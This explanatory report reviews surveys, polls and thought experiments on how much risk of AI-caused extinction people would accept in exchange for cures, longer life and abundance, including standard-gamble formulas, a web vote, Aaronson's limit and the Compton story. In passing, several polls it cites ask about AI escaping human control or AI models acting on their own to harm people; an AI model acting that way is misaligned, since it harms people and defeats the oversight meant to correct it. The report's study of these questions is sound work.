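# Surveys and experiments on trading AI extinction risk for cures, longer life and abundance

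## What a trade-off question asks

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) promote it as a route to cures, longer lives and abundance, meaning goods so plentiful that people need not work for a living. Some of their leaders also think it could end in catastrophe. *should we build asi*, a personal web page with a vote on the question, collects several of their estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has discussed a roughly 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival, has spoken of a 10% to 20% chance "that it goes bad". A trade-off question states a benefit and a probability of catastrophe, and the respondent accepts or rejects the two together.

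Few researchers have asked exactly that question about AI. Most of the method comes from health economists, who have long asked patients what risk of death they would accept for a cure.

In a simple hypothetical case, an AI project would end all disease with probability 1 − *p* and kill every human being with probability *p*. If nobody builds it, life goes on as it does now. Almost everyone would agree to the project at *p* = 0, and hardly anyone would at *p* = 1. A person's maximum acceptable risk is the highest *p* at which they would still agree. For some people it may be zero however good the offer, which means they refuse to trade.

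### Estimating, tolerating and trading a risk

Most survey questions about AI and extinction ask how likely it is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an adapted version of the question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. Pollsters ask the general public similar questions. Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 US adults for Politico in September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate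 one.

All of these answers are beliefs about the world. A trade-off question fixes the probability in advance and asks for a preference. A person's risk estimate doesn't show whether they want the project unless you also know the highest risk they would accept. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and would accept 30% to end all disease wants the project. Someone who puts it at 2% but would accept only 0.1% does not, even though they would appear less worried in an ordinary poll.

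Asking people to rate a risk's severity as well as its likelihood describes the danger more fully, but still leaves out what anyone would gain by taking the risk. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) gave respondents one slider for the likelihood that AI leads to extinction in the next decade or two, and another for how much extinction would matter to society, from negligible to catastrophic.

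A question about tolerance asks for a limit but names no benefit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety policies, recommends that each company state the maximum risk it is willing to accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. This is reasonable to ask of a company, which presumably knows why it is taking the risk. It makes less sense to ask the public, because the question offers them nothing in return. Taken literally, the right answer is zero, and a respondent who gives a higher number has assumed some benefit. The software vendor Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* gives a small example, though it put a question of this sort to AI models and so is not evidence about people. The text that GPT-5.4 generated to justify its choice, a limit of 0.1% to 1%, included "solving major global problems" as the benefit.

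Some surveys come closer to a trade-off question but leave out part of it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has "risk-benefit tradeoffs" in its subtitle, but its 1,100 participants rated the risk and the benefit of statements such as AI escaping human control separately, so nobody had to accept a risk to get a benefit. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes the six-country version of the September Politico poll, which made people choose between pausing AI development to reduce risks and continuing it for "significant benefits". The poll gave no odds, so one person who chose the pause may have had a 1% risk in mind and another 50%.

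### Three ways to put the question

The simplest format is a yes or no vote at a fixed risk. In the scenario on *should we build asi*, experts have worked out how to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task, and a global majority vote decides whether they build it. If they do, there is a 90% chance that every disease is cured, people live as long as they want and everyone is wealthier than the richest person today, and a 10% chance that everyone dies.

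A vote like this is easy to answer and resembles a decision the public might face, but it reveals little about any one voter. A yes means the voter's maximum acceptable risk is at least 10%, while a no means it is lower, which could be 9%, one in a million or zero. The offer also bundles cures, lifespan and money, so a yes doesn't show which of them mattered to the voter. Researchers can recover some of this information with a survey experiment that randomly assigns different versions of the question. If each respondent answers only one question, with a risk of 1%, 5% or 20%, the share who say yes at each level estimates the share of people whose limit is at or above it.

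The second format is an open-ended question about the highest risk a person would accept. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* gives the medical version: what percentage risk of immediate death would you accept in return for perfect health? Each person answers with a number, so researchers can distinguish a voter who would accept a 9% risk from one who would accept only one in a million. They can also repeat the question with a larger benefit and see whether the same person's number changes.

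People find it hard to come up with such numbers unprompted, so interviewers usually reach them through a series of questions. In *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health*, subjects could stay in their current health or take a hypothetical treatment for all their health problems, which would end in either perfect health or death. This is nearly the same as the invented example, except that only the subject could die. A computer program moved the odds up and down until the subject had no preference between the two options, and showed the risk of death by blacking out faces in a grid of 100. Other studies start with a guaranteed cure and gradually lower its chance of success. Either method can fail. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire*, which tried a single question instead of a series, cites an earlier attempt by post that failed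 because many patients had trouble understanding the task.

The size of the risk steps also matters, more for extinction than for surgery. The program with the faces changed the risk in steps of 1%, so it couldn't distinguish a person who would accept at most one chance in a thousand from a person who would accept none, since both would turn down 1%.

In the third format, the discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options whose features vary each time. One choice might be between a project that ends cancer at a 1% risk of extinction and one that ends all disease at a 5% risk. From the pattern of choices, researchers estimate how much weight each feature carries, and from the weights they can calculate a maximum acceptable risk. This format is the best suited to finding out which of the promised benefits people accept the risk for, and whether they care who receives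 them. Its drawback is that respondents never state a limit themselves, so researchers have to infer it with a statistical model. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022) point out in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* that the usual calculation takes one risk at a time and holds the others fixed, whereas real decisions involve several risks at once.

### The standard-gamble formula

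The medical questions are based on the standard gamble, a choice between a certain, middling outcome and a gamble between a better outcome and death. It rests on expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes the usual procedure. Death counts as 0 and perfect health as 1. The researcher finds the chance of a cure at which the respondent has no preference between the gamble and living with the illness, and that chance is the value of living with the illness. For example, *What utility scores do mental health service users* explains that a person who cannot decide whether to run a 10% risk of death for a 90% chance of full health values their present state at 0.9.

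The AI question is the same gamble with a different unknown. The middling outcome is now the present, and the thing to measure is the promised future. Let extinction be worth 0, the present 1 and the promised future *B*, where *B* is greater than 1. Then:

- Declining the project is worth 1.
- Accepting it is worth (1 − *p*) × *B* + *p* × 0, which is (1 − *p*)*B*.
- The two are equal when (1 − *p*)*B* = 1, so that *p* = 1 − 1/*B* = (*B* − 1)/*B*.

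That last expression is the maximum acceptable risk. Below it the project is worth more than the present, and above it less.

| Value of the promised future (*B*) | Calculation | Maximum acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.01 / 1.01 | about 1% |
| 1.25 | 0.25 / 1.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | 50% |

Rearranged as *B* = 1/(1 − *p*), the formula also gives the minimum value a person must place on the promised future to accept a given risk. At a 10% risk, anyone who votes yes must value it at 1.11 or more. If the formula describes people who vote no, they must think that a world with no disease, open-ended lifespans and wealth for everyone is less than about 11% better than this one.

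That sounds absurd partly because of the unit. A value of 1 is the whole distance between extinction and the present, so *B* − 1 is the gain from success as a fraction of everything extinction would destroy. (Equivalently, the highest acceptable odds of disaster, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal the gain divided by the loss, *B* − 1.) A respondent who thinks only of their own remaining years weighs a modest loss against a large gain. Someone who also counts all the people who would otherwise live after them has a far bigger loss to weigh. Unless success improves those later lives in proportion, their *B* is close to 1, so they can want the cures very badly and still accept almost no risk.

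The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets a much higher break-even risk by counting only people now alive and measuring value in expected years of life. He uses 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so *B* is 35 and the break-even risk is about 97%.

The formula works only if all three outcomes can be measured on one scale. If a person regards extinction as so bad that no finite benefit could offset any chance of it, there is no *B* to calculate. The formula also weights outcomes by their stated probabilities, while people tend to give very small probabilities more weight than that.

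It also assumes that the respondent believes the stated odds. Suppose someone's *B* is 1.25, so they would accept a 20% risk. If they are told the risk is 15% but believe it is closer to 30%, they will say no, and a researcher who assumes they believed the 15% will wrongly conclude that their limit is below it. *should we build asi* lists estimates from well-known computer scientists underneath its 10% offer, including one of around 20% from Yoshua Bengio. A voter who reads that far may well answer using his estimate instead of the 10%.

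The answer also depends on what respondents think will happen if nobody builds the project. In the invented example life goes on as before, but a real respondent may not assume that. *quick polls on agi doom*, a set of informal polls, also asked about several things a person has to settle before answering, including the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and how much safer AI would become after a pause of years or decades. If declining means getting a similar cure later and more safely, then declining is worth more than 1. If its value is *A*, the maximum acceptable risk becomes 1 − *A*/*B*. With *B* at 1.25 and *A* at 1.2, that maximum drops from 20% to 4%. Bostrom argues in the opposite direction, comparing the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who will die soon without a risky operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, where a person who declines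 to play keeps what they have. Respondents who picture the operation will answer the same question differently from those who picture Russian roulette.

### What to look for in the answers

Under the formula, tolerance for risk should rise with the benefit, though unevenly. A person who would accept a 5% risk has a *B* of about 1.05, and doubling the gain should nearly double their limit, to about 9.5%. For someone who already values the promised future at 10, the limit is 90%, and raising *B* to 20 lifts it only to 95%, a change that a survey could easily miss. An answer that doesn't change when the benefit grows is therefore much stronger evidence against the formula when the answer is low.

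In the invented example, the cure and the danger both reach everybody. A study can instead offer the cure only to, say, the respondent's family or people not yet born, while the risk still falls on everybody. The formula doesn't predict how this would change answers, since *B* is whatever the respondent takes the benefit to be. But who bears the risk affects how useful the medical evidence is, because a patient who takes the standard gamble risks only their own life. Accepting the AI project also risks the lives of people who would have refused, and the patient's answer doesn't show how they feel about that.

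The formula gives a limit of zero only when *B* is 1, that is, when the promised future is no better than the present. So a respondent who agrees that a world without disease would be better, but still accepts no risk, is not doing this calculation. Someone who rejects a 10% risk might still accept a smaller one, and a zero in reply to a single offer may be a very small number rounded down. To tell a refusal to trade from a low limit, a researcher has to raise the benefit several times, offer risks far below 1%, and see whether the answer ever changes.

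## Direct offers of utopia against extinction

Searches up to October 2026 found no poll or randomised experiment that gave people a probability of extinction from AI together with a concrete benefit, and varied the size of the benefit or who received it. The searches did not cover every polling firm and preprint server, so such a study may exist.

Two academic questionnaires asked about AI risk but did not offer respondents a direct trade between extinction risk and benefits. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, respondents rated the likelihood and severity of extinction, then chose whether society should accelerate AI progress, keep the current pace, slow down or pause indefinitely. None of the options specified a benefit or a probability. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, participants scored each development separately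 for risk and benefit. They gave AI escaping human control 57.2% for risk and −23.8% for benefit, on scales where a negative number means low perceived risk or benefit.

### A forum poll with a handful of answers

The closest thing to a direct measurement is one item in *quick polls on agi doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good: "At what P(doom) is it unacceptable to develop AGI?" P(doom) is the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. The question names no benefit, but a list of considerations below it includes an indefinite lifespan for people now alive, a life without work and an end to factory farming. Respondents had to decide for themselves how likely and how good these would be, so two people who gave the same number may have had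 quite different futures in mind.

The median answer for the highest acceptable risk was 1%. In another of the polls, the median estimate of the chance that AGI would cause mass loss of life was 15%, from 12 answers. If the same people gave both sets of answers, their median estimate of the risk would be about fifteen times their median limit for building AGI. But only five to seven people answered the question about the limit, and they may not be the ones who gave the estimates. The polls' author wasn't sure that so few answers meant anything.

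Respondents also disagreed about what counted as doom when they set their limits. The first poll asked them to pick the mildest scenario they would still call doom, from a list that ran from mass suffering, through extinction, to a future in which everyone is much better off but inequality has grown. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count a loss of human control as doom. One person who did set their limit at 80%, explaining that an AI in charge of the world would probably still deal with poverty and ageing, and that most of the doom they had in mind was of this mild kind. Their answer is not evidence of a willingness to risk extinction, and it can't sensibly be included in the same median as an answer from someone who was thinking of everyone dying.

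Another commenter refused to trade. They argued that setting any limit on acceptable risk means choosing what share of the world's population you are willing to kill in expectation, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. They considered a limit that implies a million expected deaths as "monstrous" as one that implies a billion, and said no amount of leisure, space travel or immortality makes either acceptable. The reply was that even a 0.01% chance of extinction comes to roughly a million expected deaths, so the refusal rules out tiny risks too. Billions of people will also die over the coming decades if nobody builds AGI, and AGI might prevent some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic.

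Whether that reply works depends on whether deaths you risk causing weigh the same as deaths you fail to prevent, and the commenter evidently thought they don't. The commenter also wrote that nobody may "unilaterally decide to roll the dice on omnicide", and the person replying picked up on "unilaterally" and asked whether a vote at the United Nations would make it all right. A fair vote would partly meet the objection that a few people are deciding for everyone, but not the objection to taking the risk at all. People could set a slider's limit to zero for either reason, so that answer doesn't show which objection they hold.

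### Adam Kruger's global vote

Adam Kruger's web page *should we build asi* is a vote on whether to build artificial superintelligence, given a 90% chance of cures, long life and wealth against a 10% chance of extinction.

Some people who vote no may not want the 90% outcome itself, rather than just fearing the 10%. *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a set of informal US polls, surveyed a few hundred people at a time through a paid online service and weighted the answers to match the census. When asked whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the freedom to change their mind, 66% said yes and 14% said no. Abundance was much less popular, with 51% favouring and 25% opposing a world in which everyone works on whatever they like and robots do the rest. The author suspected that the robots had raised fears about jobs, so a second version had the goods appear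 by magic, at nobody's expense, but support fell to 38%. A third version, which multiplied everyone's real income by ten, got 39%.

So Kruger's promise of wealth may put off some of the people whom the promise of long life attracts. Under the standard-gamble formula, a voter who finds a world without work a bit bleak has a lower *B*, and will reject a 10% risk without being unusually afraid of extinction. But the polls are hard to compare because, as one of the author's readers pointed out, the immortality question was about what respondents would choose for themselves, while the others were about what would be good for the world. Kruger offers every benefit to everyone, and people who would happily take immortality for themselves may be less keen on a world where nobody has to die.

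The same author found that 6% of Americans thought building superintelligence was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one. That question included no benefits or odds, so it is a useful baseline. A researcher could give the bare question to one group and Kruger's paragraph to another, then measure how much the promised benefits reduce opposition. Other groups could see only the cures or only the money. The experiment wouldn't cost much, since the author paid 23 cents per answer.

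Kruger's odds are also simpler than any real forecast. The experts in his scenario are confident about what could happen, and the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 100%. That leaves no chance that superintelligence turns out to be useful but disappointing, or that people survive but lose control of their future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI company a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The plane comparison shows how large 10% is, but it's less useful as a guide to how people should vote. A flight is worth very little next to a cure for every disease, so a person can turn down the plane and accept Kruger's offer without contradicting themselves.

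Voters may not accept the stipulated odds. In the polls on immortality, many people typed in worries about overpopulation and inequality, so the author ran the question again and stipulated that both problems were solved. The answers hardly changed. The author guesses that people were objecting out of a general feeling about immortality rather than over any specific problem. But respondents may instead have disbelieved the stipulation, in which case telling people that the risk is exactly 10% may not have much effect either.

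Putting the gamble to a majority vote adds other motives. One vote among billions will almost certainly not change the result, so people can use it just to show what they think of AI companies. The result also applies to those who voted against it, so someone who would take the gamble alone might vote no for their sake. Others who would never make the decision for everyone might still vote yes, because the gamble would go ahead only if a majority agreed.

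Underneath the question, Kruger lists quotations to show that the scenario is "not purely hypothetical". Of the estimates he quotes, only Geoffrey Hinton's is plainly about extinction. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, put the chance that AI "will wipe us out" at 10% to 20%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives fuller wording for two of the others. Yoshua Bengio spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Many people could survive such a catastrophe. A voter who reads these quotations just below an offer in which everyone dies will probably take them all as forecasts of extinction.

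It's hard to guess how the quotations affect the vote, because they make 10% look like a normal figure, which might reassure people, but also make the danger look real.

No tally of the votes appears to be documented, and even a full tally would be weak evidence of public opinion because the voters chose themselves. Suppose 30% of the public would vote yes, but supporters are three times as likely as opponents to find the page and vote. Out of every 1,000 people, the 300 supporters would then count as 900 against 700 opponents, and yes would win with 56% of the vote. More votes wouldn't fix this, because the later voters would be self-selected in the same way.

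### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Unlike Kruger's voters, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson was able to give a number, in 2023, for the largest risk he would accept in return for one particular benefit. He called this limit his Faust parameter, after the legendary scholar who sells his soul to the devil for knowledge. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Aaronson wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2% if people would "learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions".

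In the formula, a 2% limit gives a *B* of about 1.02, which would mean that Aaronson values knowing the answers at about a fiftieth of everything extinction would destroy. How much that is depends on what you think extinction destroys. AI Impacts converts the 2% into about 160 million expected deaths, not counting people not yet born.

Aaronson's answer is much better specified than those on the forum because it includes the benefit. But it is only one man's answer, hedged with "might be", and it concerns knowledge, so we can't infer from it what risk he would accept for cures or longer life. He would vote no at 10% if he valued Kruger's package no more than that knowledge, but he could consistently vote yes if he valued it much more.

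Aaronson's limit is still useful because, as AI Impacts notes, many people have estimated the risk from AI but few have tried to set an acceptable limit. AI Impacts puts the median AI researcher's estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% to 10%, depending on how the question is framed. Aaronson's limit is well below that, so someone who accepted both his limit and that estimate would have to oppose the project.

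### Alexander's objection about repeated bets

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. He accepts that technology is usually a great bet and thinks excessive caution about nuclear power and housing has done serious harm, but he objects to the size of the stake. The Kelly criterion, a rule from gambling theory, gives the fraction of your money to put on a favourable bet so that it grows fastest over the long run. That fraction is never all of your money when you can lose the whole stake, and Alexander argues that developing a technology that could kill everyone means betting everything.

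Take a gambler with $100 and a coin that comes up heads 75% of the time. Heads doubles the stake and tails loses it, so every toss is a good bet. If the gambler stakes everything on each of ten tosses:

- The average result is about $5,770, which looks wonderful.
- The chance of winning all ten tosses is 0.75 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 5.6%. A gambler that lucky has $102,400.
- In the other 94.4% of cases the gambler has nothing.

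Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler bets half of their money on each flip of this coin. The average result is lower, but they are more likely than not to finish with at least $640, and no run of tails can leave them with nothing.

The same thing happens with extinction. Suppose each of a series of AI projects has a 10% chance of killing everyone and, if it succeeds, makes the world 1.25 times as good. The maximum acceptable risk for a gain of that size is 20%, so each project is acceptable under the formula. After 20 projects, the expected value is about 10.5 times that of the present. But there is an 88% chance that everyone is dead, and all the expected value comes from the other 12%, in which the world is 87 times as good as it is now. If the risk per project were Aaronson's 2%, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 50% at the 35th project.

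Someone who really does value the final world 87 times as much as this one should go ahead with all 20 projects, just as a gambler who wants only the highest average winnings should stake everything every time. The Kelly criterion suits a gambler for whom each extra dollar matters less than the last. So the objection casts doubt on whether anyone's values keep rising as steeply as the 87-fold figure assumes, not on the formula. Suppose you think no world could be more than twice as good as this one. Once a few successes have made the world 1.9 times as good as today's, the most you should risk to get the rest is 1 − 1.9/2, or 5%, and that limit keeps falling as the world improves.

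How strongly this example counts against Aaronson depends on the number of gambles. It doesn't apply to him if a single successful superintelligence would make all later gambles unnecessary, because the 2% risk would be taken only once. But if each new generation of AI brings its own risk, people need to limit the total risk across the whole series, not just the risk of each project. Keeping the total at 2% over 20 projects would leave about 0.1% for each.

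The gambler's remedy of betting only part of your money also doesn't carry over very well, because developers can't stake only part of humanity on a superintelligence. They can go in small steps and stop if one goes badly, which some of Alexander's readers took to be the true lesson of the Kelly criterion, but that helps only if people survive the first failures. Other readers objected that not building AI is also a gamble, because a declining civilisation still has to get through nuclear weapons and pandemics without whatever help AI could have given. This is a fair point, but it needs an estimate of how much AI would reduce those dangers, which would have to be large to justify repeatedly taking a 10% risk.

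*Risky choices with potentially 'fatal' outcomes*, presented by Maier, Kellen and colleagues at a 2023 conference, describes an experiment on how people handle bets like these. In each of 100 rounds, a player chose between a safe gamble and one that paid better on average but had a small chance of "extinction", which ended the player's earning. In one version of the game, extinction also wiped out everything the player had already earned. In the other, players kept what they had, so the best plan was to play safe early and take risks towards the end, when there was little future earning left to lose.

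Players took far too many risks in the early rounds, and a large proportion soon went extinct. They partly understood the difference between the versions, since those who could keep their earnings waited longer before their first risky choice and took more risks near the end. A later comparison of the two versions found some risk aversion among players who could keep their earnings, so the recklessness isn't universal. The researchers have since extended the game to three kinds of extinction and near-extinction in *Decision making under extinction risk*, which reports three experiments.

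The players risked only their own money, so their choices don't show what risk to human life they would accept. They do suggest that people are poor at noticing how a small risk adds up. If so, a survey respondent who accepts a 2% risk for one AI project probably hasn't considered how the risk would add up over 35 of them.

### Compton's three in a million

At least one person, Arthur Compton, seems to have set a limit on extinction risk while running part of a project that might have caused extinction. He led the Metallurgical Laboratory, a branch of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of the project's scientists worried that the heat of the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and quickly end all life on Earth. They couldn't safely test this by experiment, so they had to calculate whether it could happen.

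In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published her recollection of a conversation with Compton. AI Impacts quote her as saying that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. She wrote that the figure was slightly lower and the work continued.

The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, rejected this in 1976, saying there had never been any such probability because ignition "is simply impossible". AI Impacts still thinks Compton probably did set the limit, because he never disputed the article in the three years between its publication and his death, and was still giving lectures the month before he died. This is weak evidence, since he may never have read the article or may not have thought it worth correcting. It's also suspicious that the result fell just under the limit, as tends to happen when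 a story has been retold for years. But Bethe was denying the estimate, not the limit, and Compton could have chosen three in a million before the calculations settled the matter.

If the story is true, the limit of three in a million is remarkable because Compton feared that Germany would get the bomb first. He told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind. Read literally, that is a refusal to accept any such risk, which is hard to reconcile with a numerical limit. Perhaps he considered three in a million to be effectively zero. Even so, AI Impacts calculates that it amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people.

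Aaronson's limit is more than 6,000 times as high as Compton's, and the risk in Kruger's vote is more than 30,000 times as high. Compton could ask for three in a million because physicists knew how to calculate the risk. Nobody has an agreed method for calculating the risk from superintelligence, so a developer who adopted Compton's limit couldn't show that a system met it, and would in practice be agreeing not to build it. The higher figures therefore don't have to mean that AI researchers have become reckless.

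Physicists had a similar argument in 1999, with scientific knowledge as the benefit, after media reports that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States might destroy the planet. A report published by CERN, the European physics laboratory, put the chance of one such disaster at no more than two in a hundred million and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed, writing that a risk of that size implied 120 expected deaths and that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. He used the accepted limits for radiation hazards to propose a ceiling of one in a quadrillion per year, and a far lower one if future generations count. Brookhaven's own safety report first described its bounds as comfortable, and its final version took no position on what risk would be acceptable.

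Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of extinction for the answers to all the great questions, while Kent would accept almost no risk for the answers to a few questions in physics. This doesn't show that people accept more risk for more knowledge, because the two men set their limits in different ways. Kent started from the number of deaths that regulators already tolerate and never put a value on the physics, so a collider that promised more knowledge wouldn't have raised his limit.

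Kent also wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on the limit well before anyone proposed to run it. That would have ruled out Compton, who had a stake in finishing the bomb. A small group of scientists and officials probably made the decision about the atmosphere, and the public didn't learn of it until many years later.

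## Polls that put AI's benefits and dangers to the same respondents

Pollsters now ask about AI almost every week, and in several recent polls they asked the same people about both its benefits and its dangers. They didn't ask how much danger a given benefit would justify. But the results do show what people want done about AI and which of the promised benefits they believe in, and both would affect how people answer that question.

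### Safety now, benefits later

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, surveyed 2,000 US adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Respondents read short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI and answered questions about the benefits and risks of both. Only 5% wanted either technology as quickly as possible. For superhuman AI, 64% said developers should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or never build it. The summary gives only a combined figure for those two answers. For expert-level AI, 40% would wait for proof of safety and 17% would never build it.

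Waiting for proof is very attractive because it offers the same benefits later at almost no risk. Even people who badly want the cures should choose it, unless they expect to die before the cures arrive. Under the standard-gamble formula, if there is a safe route to the same cures, hardly any risk is worth taking to get them sooner, so we can learn very little from the 64% about how much people value the benefits.

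A further problem is that two-thirds of respondents thought advanced AI without proper safeguards had at least a 61% chance of causing "significant harm to humanity". Someone who believes that would reject unregulated development even if they would accept a risk of up to 50%, far more than anyone has offered them.

The survey asked respondents to rate reasons for and against developing advanced AI. The strongest reasons in favour were solving major social and scientific problems and creating abundance. The strongest reasons against were human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The survey did not ask what chance of extinction respondents would accept in exchange for abundance.

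The institute campaigns on this subject, so polls by news organisations are a useful check on its results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September 2026. Americans were optimistic about scientific advances, including medical discoveries, but most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development, not stop it. These answers are consistent, since slower development could still produce the discoveries. A trade-off question would have to specify how many years later the cures would come and how much safer the delay would make everyone.

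The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same week. Of its 1,277 respondents, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The pollsters also asked which mattered more for the United States, and 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. This question at least makes people weigh safety against a national lead, but someone who doesn't care about beating China may care a great deal about curing cancer.

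In an Associated Press-NORC poll the following month, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most said the same about growing the economy. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call safety very important without giving up growth. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

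September 2026 was unusual because AI company leaders themselves were calling for a slowdown, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed that news. But Pew Research Center (2026) had already found in June that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

When the September Politico poll asked Americans to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know, The Blaze reports. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. These results don't show whether anyone who saw that risk still chose to continue, because 63% and 31% add up to only 94%, so the two groups may not overlap at all. Politico would have to publish the answers to one question broken down by the answers to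 the other to show how many people were in both.

Polls also describe the danger in words that don't specify a probability. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that only 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction. The difference probably reflects the wording more than a change of opinion, since a person can be concerned about a 1% risk without calling it high.

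### When no benefit is enough

The closest question to one about refusing the trade comes from a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). Respondents were asked whether they agreed with several moral statements. About 26.5% agreed at least somewhat that "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence," while 49.5% disagreed and the rest did neither. When the statement was that the potential benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI, 35.6% agreed and 33.8% disagreed.

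About a quarter of Americans agreed that no benefit could justify AI, but the statement did not mention extinction, and respondents had just read a description of AI that gave self-driving cars, photo applications and medical research as examples. Some may have agreed because they hate what AI is doing to art. Others may have thought it presumptuous for humans to create AI, since 28.9% also agreed that humanity should not have the power to do so. Those who disagreed accept today's AI for its benefits, but might still refuse any chance of everyone dying.

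The same survey shows that a trade-off question would make sense to most people. About 86% called AI at least somewhat risky for society and 75% called it at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 60% of respondents must have seen both a risk and a benefit. Eom and colleagues didn't ask how much risk they would accept for the benefits.

### Which benefits people expect

People find some of the benefits that AI companies promise much more believable than others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 what effect AI would have over the next ten years. For medical research and discoveries, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. For the US economy, the figures were 19% and 38%.

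Later polls also found little faith in AI's economic promises. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. About a third saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, but only 13% saw a big chance that it would create many new jobs. Only 20% saw a big chance that it would make people more productive, which was smaller than the share who saw a high risk of human extinction.

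Distrust of the companies may explain part of this. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% of adults thought that AI companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances. 78% thought the companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were trying to give themselves more power. Someone with those views could believe that AI will produce great wealth but doubt that any of it will reach them.

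This matters because a person who doubts the benefit will appear to be more afraid of the risk than they really are. Let *q* be the probability they give to the promised future actually arriving, assuming that AI doesn't kill everyone, and suppose that life otherwise stays as it is now:

- If everyone survives, the project is worth *qB* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + *q*(*B* − 1).
- The maximum acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 1/(1 + *q*(*B* − 1)).

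| Belief in the benefit (*q*) | Effective value of the offer, if *B* is 1.25 | Maximum acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 20% |
| 50% | 1.125 | about 11% |
| 20% | 1.05 | about 5% |

All three people in the table want the promised future equally. The person who gives it a 20% chance would reject a 10% risk of extinction. A researcher who assumed this person believed the offer would wrongly conclude that they didn't much want that future.

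Disbelief could also make two equally valued benefits look unequal. Suppose everyone would accept up to a 20% risk for guaranteed cures or for guaranteed wealth, but no risk for a benefit they doubt. If the shares who believed in cures and in wealth matched the 57% and 19% in the Annenberg poll, 57% would accept a 10% risk for cures and only 19% would accept it for wealth. A survey would then seem to show that people value health far more than money. These numbers are only an illustration, because people who expect AI to help medical research may not expect it to end all disease.

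### Whether people want what is on offer

The small paid polls on immortality and abundance asked Americans about several such futures without mentioning any risk.

| What the question described | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Living forever in perfect health yourself | 66% | 14% |
| Being preserved at death and revived decades later to live forever | 27% | 46% |
| Making longer healthy life a top priority for humanity | 35% | 35% |
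| Everyone works on what they like while robots do the rest | 51% | 25% |
| The same freedom, with the goods made by magic | 38% | 34% |
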